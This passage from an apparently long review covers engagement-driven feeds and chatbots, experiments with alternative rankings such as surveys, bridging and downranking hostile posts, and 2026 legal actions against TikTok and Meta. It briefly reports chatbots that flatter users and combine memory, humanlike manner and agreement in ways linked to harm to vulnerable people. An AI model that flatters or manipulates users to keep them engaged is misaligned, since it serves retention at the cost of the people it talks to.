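The paper's argument about culture is that ideas, songs, customs and beliefs compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. In the past both kinds needed people to spread them, so a practice that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it. Human communication was also slow, which gave people time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness most people now have of spam.

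AI could weaken both protections. It can create variants of an idea, test them and pass them on, so the idea's survival may depend less on the health of the people who hold it. A/B tests and recommenders have already made content more addictive, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Stronger AI could search much faster and more systematically, finding more divisive politics and more persuasive conspiracy theories before people learn to resist them. This could happen even if every system only tried to appeal to people. As AI systems make up more of the audience, human creators may also start writing for them, as many now write for ranking algorithms.

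The paper's example of a pattern that suits machines is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it widely, and their accounts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

The claim about speed has more support than the claim about carriers. Companies already test variants automatically, and the ad-writing model shows that they can train a generator on the results. But a platform that depends on human attention still has to attract people, and generated music has so far drawn few listeners on Deezer. The historical protection is also weaker than the argument suggests, since harmful customs have often lasted for centuries in communities that otherwise did well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios,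 points out that they all assume AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power.

### From feeds to chatbots

Several papers from 2026 argue that developers of generative AI are repeating the history of recommender systems. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes social media optimisers as competent systems with a badly chosen goal, which learn to produce envy if envy increases scrolling. The paper blames short-term goals that leave out many of the people affected.

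*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies that had optimised recommenders for clicks and likes turned to long-term value, but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. The researchers, who work at Google, expect companies to repeat this mistake with chatbots, with higher stakes because people use chatbots to think, learn and manage their feelings. A rating given after one answer can't show whether a skill will fade over a year. The researchers cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise.

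Such effects could build on one another. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report from a European think tank, argues that each exchange adds to what a system knows about the user, which makes the next exchange more persuasive. A chatbot's memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree may each be fairly harmless alone, but the report traces several deaths and breakdowns to their combination over weeks or months in people who were already vulnerable. These cases show that the pattern can occur, but not how often it does or how many equally vulnerable people the same chatbots helped.

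### Objections

A more capable model could serve people better, because it can read what they say they want. A person could ask for local news without the arguments, and a language model could find it. *llms will soon disrupt algorithmic media feeds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that readers will use such models to escape feeds designed to capture attention. This is probably the most important objection, because it implies that greater capability would be a remedy.

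The effect of a more capable model depends on who sets its goal. *LessWrong Feed*, written by the developers of that site's feed, reports that very few users adjust their settings, even when doing so would give them something they like more. Most people will therefore get the default, and on most platforms the company that chooses it earns more when they stay longer. Optimising for what people say they prefer can also go too far, as the popularity of sycophantic answers shows. A model that can predict exactly what someone wants to hear can be used for or against that person's interests.

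Another objection is that people abandon products they regret using. This limits the harm and helps explain why some quality measures show benefits after months or years. But people leave only when they notice a problem and have somewhere better to go. In the two-selves model, a user may keep coming back even when the platform leaves them almost no benefit. Users who leave may also lose their contacts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to grow as more of social life passes through AI. Denton and colleagues add that systems built for retention can worsen addiction, so users may keep returning without being satisfied.

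Human taste may also be too erratic for prediction to improve much further. On new batches of live conversations, Meta's reward models for chat picked the reply that annotators preferred only 50% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Training on the new batch raised accuracy to about 67% at best. Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement among people, which no model can remove.

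However, Meta used these same models to achieve its engagement gains, and a weak reward model was enough to improve its ad-writing model. A limit on prediction accuracy would slow the growth of engagement, but it would not make the results easier to foresee. Weak reward models reach their turning points sooner, so optimising against them is more likely to produce a result nobody wanted, as happened with version 12.

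The oldest objection is that people feared novels, comics and television in turn, and society survived them all. Research on social media partly supports this objection. As CFG acknowledges, analyses that pool many studies find only a small average link between social media use and depressive symptoms in adolescents, and the results vary with how researchers measure both. CFG replies that these averages combine people who benefit with people who suffer, and that platforms hold the detailed data that could distinguish the two groups.

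That reply is partly right, but severe harm to a large share of users would show up even in an average, so the research does put some limit on how bad the effects of feeds have been. It is much weaker evidence about future effects. A novelist or television producer could not watch each member of the audience, change the work to suit them and try again the same day. If earlier fears were exaggerated partly because people had time to adapt, the record is reassuring only while media change slowly enough for people to adapt again.

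## Feeds ranked for goals other than engagement

If feeds harm people because they are ranked for engagement, the obvious remedy is to rank them for something else. Companies and researchers have tried four main alternatives: people's answers to surveys, approval from people who usually disagree with each other, a language model's assessment of each post, and limits on the influence of very active accounts. Designers seldom drop engagement altogether. They usually add the new score to an existing formula, or use it to reorder posts that an engagement ranking has already chosen.

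### Predicting survey answers

Ranking by surveys relies on a model that predicts the answers of people who weren't asked. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one for Facebook's short videos. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no, and a small model learns to predict them from the main ranking model's existing predictions and from further data about the user and the video. Its estimate then enters the ranking formula. In simplified form:

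score = engagement score + weight × predicted chance of a "yes"

If the weight is 0.2, a video with an engagement score of 0.50 and a 30% chance of a "yes" gets a total of 0.56. A video with an engagement score of 0.45 and a 70% chance of a "yes" gets 0.59, so it ranks higher.

When the simple rules Facebook previously used judged that a video matched someone's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the survey model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reports better retention but gives no figure. If the ratings came from the same survey question whose answers the model had learned to predict, their improvement is weak evidence that users were better off. The same problem affected OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update.

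Other platforms ask different questions. *USM* (2024) describes a survey that asks whether people liked the videos they had recently watched. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) asks about people's future intentions, and finds that the answers predict next-day return better than engagement signals or other surveys do. But a platform that chooses questions by how well they predict return visits could reject a useful one. If people kept returning to a feed they regretted using, a question that revealed their regret would predict return visits badly.

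### Approval from both sides

Bridging algorithms promote posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 80% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers like one post, while 45% of left-wing readers and 40% of right-wing readers like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post gets more likes. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its approval in the less favourable group, which gives the first post 10 and the second 40.

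The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it favours notes supported by people on both sides of the main division over a post. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated such notes as more helpful and that the notes corrected false information better. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments engaging a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful.

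A new post has no ratings from either side, so some systems look for qualities in the text that may help people get along. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) tests this approach. The approach makes bridging easier to apply, but it replaces people's approval with a model's judgement of the wording.

### Scoring posts against stated values

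In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users set a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 basic values, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6, and the system calculates:

score = Σ (user's weight for value *i* × post's rating for value *i*)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about cooking for a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A post celebrating a company takeover, rated 6 for achievement and 4 for power, scores 3 − 4 = −1.

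GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the human average than a typical annotator's were. In a later test, 141 people saw their ordinary X feed beside one ranked by a value important to them. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Feeds that combined several values were harder to recognise.

The method can also show people mostly views they already hold. A post that contradicts a value gets a rating of 0, the same as a post unrelated to it. In the experiment with 141 people, each feed showed only the top 20 of about 270 posts. If somebody favours tradition, posts supporting it could take all 20 places and leave no room for criticism. Users could turn up values they don't share, but they often chose settings close to their own values. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked tweets by stated preference.

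### Moving hostile posts down on X

A language model can also identify posts for a feed to rank lower. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version published in *Science*, November 2025) tested this on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted and reordered their "For You" feed, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

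According to the paper's first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and hostility to the other party. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to others'. Each group had its own control group.

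People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad, out of 100. These differences in anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

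Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the size of the two-degree improvement with about three years of change in American attitudes. The researchers measured feelings the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the improvement lasted.

The first version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent on X. In the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time there and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes the loss of engagement as slight. The loss may not have come from removing anger itself, since the first version found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political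 ones. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day, all of which X had chosen for that person.

### Turning down the most active accounts

Another approach is to limit how much of the feed a few prolific accounts can fill. For example, a system could divide each post's score by the square root of the number of posts its author made that day. If an author posted 25 times, each post would keep a fifth of its score, so all 25 together would count as much as five posts at full score.

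William Brady and colleagues tested a feed of this general kind on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed that the researchers had designed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) explains that the new feed ranked "super-posters" lower, made toxic posts less likely and made constructive dialogue more likely. But according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the researchers made no decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. If the feed also judged content, the results may not be due entirely to the limits on accounts.

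Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The new feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election users of the new feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

The type of feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared. Neither account of the study reports time spent on Bluesky, so the trial can't show whether the extra enjoyment kept people there longer. Bluesky's users also lean left, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts on any of the feeds.

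### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They held a competition for ranking methods, selected three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 saw unchanged feeds.

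| Ranker | How it changed the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Ordered posts and comments by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar features | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
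| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on the user's interests from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The changed feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

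Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one outcome would still reach statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. But all five rankers shifted polarisation in the same direction, and the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues also found an improvement, so luck is a less likely explanation.

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. X's own ranking was apparently not maximising the time users spent there. The loss on Facebook is small for a user but may matter to the company. For comparison, Kuaishou's successful new ranker added about 41 seconds a day for an average user.

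People also reported slightly worse experiences on the changed feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this, possibly because news can be upsetting or because people missed the posts that these rankers displaced. Add News reduced hostility between parties but made the feed a little less pleasant, which might be good for a country without improving each user's welfare. But the ranker that also moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation without a significant effect on users' experiences.

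### How creators might respond

These experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so creators had no reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect that adopting such rankings across a whole platform would lead journalists and politicians to post more constructively. That is possible, since creators adapted quickly to Facebook's 2018 ranking, but they would again be adapting to a score, which they could satisfy without being more constructive. A party could ask a language model to rewrite an attack on its opponents as a compassionate personal story. The scoring rule used by Piccardi and colleagues would not demote a post with three hostile features.

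Approval from both sides is harder to fake than a compassionate tone, although somebody could create accounts that pose as opponents. Bridging, which favours posts that both sides approve of, can also rank a justified demand low because one side firmly rejects it. Limits on very active accounts would encourage people to spread their posts over several accounts, and could penalise accounts that have good reason to post often, such as a weather service.

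Survey scores can mislead even if nobody tries to exploit them. Someone with a gambling problem might truthfully say that betting videos match their interests. Meta says its survey score gives videos only a "modest boost", which limits the damage from such errors. Giving the score more weight would increase the damage, just as optimising too hard for predicted approval made image generators worse.

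### What platforms have adopted

Surveys are the most widely used alternative. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used them for ranking or in related ways, and YouTube predicts survey answers for all its users. Two other platforms at the workshop, like Facebook, had special ranking rules for political and health content.

When a feed is ranked for quality, the loss in engagement can be temporary, as YouTube and Facebook found in long tests. In Facebook's test, users were seeing only about 0.4% fewer posts after a month. But these examples may be unusually favourable, since companies have more reason to keep and publicise changes that eventually benefit them.

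Cunningham and colleagues report that companies can easily detect a fall in clicks with a test of a week or two, but that ranking changes seldom affect well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that platforms keep some users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them. It also advises against treating chronological feeds as the main alternative, because they reward frequent posting.

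## Legal action over TikTok and other feeds

Few platforms will keep a healthier ranking that reduces engagement unless a law or a court makes them. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for the largest platforms, challenged the way TikTok chooses videos. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against an engagement-based feed. In the United States, most of the pressure came from lawsuits over features such as endless scrolling.

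### The duty to look for harm

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Article 34 requires these companies to identify, at least once a year, any "systemic risks" from the design and functioning of their services. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommendation systems contribute to the risks. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the recommendations.

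A company can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody proves that its feed harmed a particular person. The duty also covers videos that are legal.

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. It said that constant new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts users into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The Commission also alleged that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, though an engagement team could read the same figures as success.

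The Commission also found TikTok's existing protections weak, because users can easily dismiss its screen-time reminders and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommendations, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. Its evidence came from TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts in behavioural addiction and other subjects. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

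### The rabbit hole

The findings of 6 November concern the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. For example, it treats repeatedly watching or liking weight-loss videos as interest and supplies more. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release, IP/26/2361, and reports that TikTok disputes the findings.

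Martin gives the fullest account of the evidence. Investigators studied TikTok's internal records and about 20,000 videos, and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips, because they believed that the harm came from repetition. They also concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

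Officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it also makes the tests hard for outsiders to judge. Counting similar videos can show that a rabbit hole exists, but measuring its effect on viewers requires different evidence. The Commission says that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, which supports the Commission's argument that TikTok should have studied them properly.

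The Commission wants TikTok to choose videos by users' stated preferences instead of inferring their interests from behaviour such as viewing time. This would change what the system learns from, which goes further than removing a feature. It could help somebody who lingers on distressing videos but doesn't want more of them. It would help less if a person with an eating disorder sincerely asked for weight-loss videos, just as users' ratings failed to protect them from flattering chatbots.

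### Preliminary findings and possible fines

"Preliminary" means the Commission has set out its case but has not ruled that TikTok broke the law. TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. EUbusiness notes that any fine must reflect the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach.

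The case could also end without a fine. The Commission closed the advertising transparency part of its investigation in December 2025 after TikTok made binding commitments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes it hard to hold platforms liable for what their users post, so lawyers for young users have focused instead on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

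The first such case to reach a jury was that of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in causing her harm. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

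In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their detailed arguments later. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) suggests these may include YouTube's claim at trial that it isn't a social media platform, and both companies' doubts about whether the evidence strayed into content that Section 230 protects. A feed's design is hard to separate from its content, because infinite scroll would keep few people watching if the videos didn't interest them.

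A second Los Angeles trial was due to cover the claims of two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who said they had begun using YouTube as early as age 3. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap also settled, days after jury selection began, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Kaley's is therefore still the only verdict from the Los Angeles cases, although thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

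State governments have also sued. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. That is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, the same proportion as the maximum DSA fine.

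Meta agreed to restrict teenagers' use at night, hide like counts from them by default and let them switch to a chronological feed. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) adds that under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day, and that the agreement needed court approval. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding, and the public may never see the reports.

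The settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, and teenagers still get the personalised feed unless they switch. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, criticised it for relying on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving".

Roughly $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta will also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. These conditions partly address the risk that a company will lose users to rivals if it adopts restrictions alone.

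### State feed laws and free speech

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for under-18s. Both laws broadly prohibit a platform from using information about a minor or the minor's device to choose or order posts, unless a parent consents. Minors can still follow accounts and search. Unlike the lawsuits over scrolling, these laws apply directly to personalised ranking.

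NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It argued that choosing and arranging posts is editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that age checks burden adults who want to read without identifying themselves.

The US Supreme Court had partly accepted the first argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression. But the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds, because whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works. The court did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, which Meta later agreed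 to do in its settlement.

This gives companies an awkward incentive to promote civility or other values of their own, because doing so makes them look more like editors, while a company that ranks purely for engagement may have the weakest claim to free-speech protection. A law that required a particular value, such as political balance, would also be much harder to defend in court than one that limited the use of personal data.

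PPC Land notes that the US government has raised similar objections to the EU's actions against technology companies, accusing the EU of censorship and threatening tariffs. European officials reply that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. That distinction is fair, but a legal video loses most of its audience if the feed rarely recommends it, and some people with depression may find videos about depression comforting.

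### Age limits and opt-outs

Other measures regulate who can use a platform. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would set a minimum age of 15 for independent accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 could use "mini accounts" through a parent's account for up to an hour a day, as Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. Member states and the European Parliament must still approve the proposal.

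Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit is only a small part of the proposal. Other provisions set design rules for social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and AI chatbots. One would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, and officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had inspired it. Because of the word "solely", a feed that ranked content 99% by watch time and 1% by survey answers might comply.

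Amnesty International's Lisa Dittmer, quoted by Computer Weekly, argues that governments should focus on "toxic design" because children also have a right to take part in the digital world. An age limit protects children only until they reach it, and doesn't change the feed they then join.

In 2026, Australia proposed letting users opt out of recommendation algorithms. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommendation system. An opt-out lets people who like their personalised feed keep it, but few people change default settings, and those who scroll most compulsively may be the least likely to.

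### The disputed evidence of harm

Meta responded to the verdicts by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Research on whole populations gives this claim some support. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, or a correlation of about 0.06. The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that existing research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

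The legal cases mostly make narrower claims. The jury found that two companies' negligence contributed substantially to one woman's harm, which could be true even if the average teenager were unaffected. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to certain subjects, especially among vulnerable users, whereas surveys of total screen time count those videos together with football clips and messages from friends. These claims still need evidence, and one person's history can't show how she would have fared without the apps.

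Platforms are in the best position to find out whether their feeds harm users. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't prove that the videos caused his death. But if TikTok measured users' well-being, comparing the control group with other users could reveal the average effect of the changes. The test also raises the question of whether a company should withhold a safety measure from millions of people to study its effects.

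### Which rules would survive a new kind of feed?

Feeds will probably change faster than the law. The table compares what would happen to each kind of rule if a platform replaced its ranking model or filled its feed with AI-generated videos.

| Rule | What it regulates | With a new ranking model | With generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on infinite scroll or autoplay | A design feature | Applies, but better recommendations could offset it | Applies |
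| Minimum age | Who can have an account | Applies, but only to children | Depends on which services the law covers |
| Right to a non-personalised feed | Users' choice | Applies | May offer little if no version avoids generated clips |
| California and New York feed laws | Use of minors' data in ranking | Applies | Uncertain |
| DSA risk duties | Harm from the whole service, including what it optimises for | Applies | Probably applies on existing platforms |

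The state laws may not cover a clip that a platform's own model makes for one viewer. They define an addictive feed as one that ranks media "generated or shared by users", and the company could argue that no user had generated or shared the clip.

The DSA defines a recommendation system more broadly, as any automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, whatever model it runs on. Companies must also carry out a new risk assessment before introducing functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. TikTok would therefore find it hard to escape its duties by replacing its ranking model or adding generated clips. A new app that made all its own videos might have a better argument that those duties don't apply, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and spreads information at its users' request.

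AI-generated content could make American lawsuits easier to bring. A company whose own model made a harmful video would struggle to claim the protection of Section 230, so lawyers could challenge the video itself as well as the feed's scrolling design. The company might still argue that the video was protected speech, a question courts have barely begun to settle. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of a Character.AI chatbot as speech.

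The DSA's duty to reduce risks is the most adaptable of these rules because it applies to effects rather than to a particular technology. This also makes it slow to enforce, since the Commission has to establish what the risks are and whether a company's measures work. Nearly three years after opening the TikTok case, the Commission has still not reached a final decision on the feed, and in that time X has replaced its entire ranking model.
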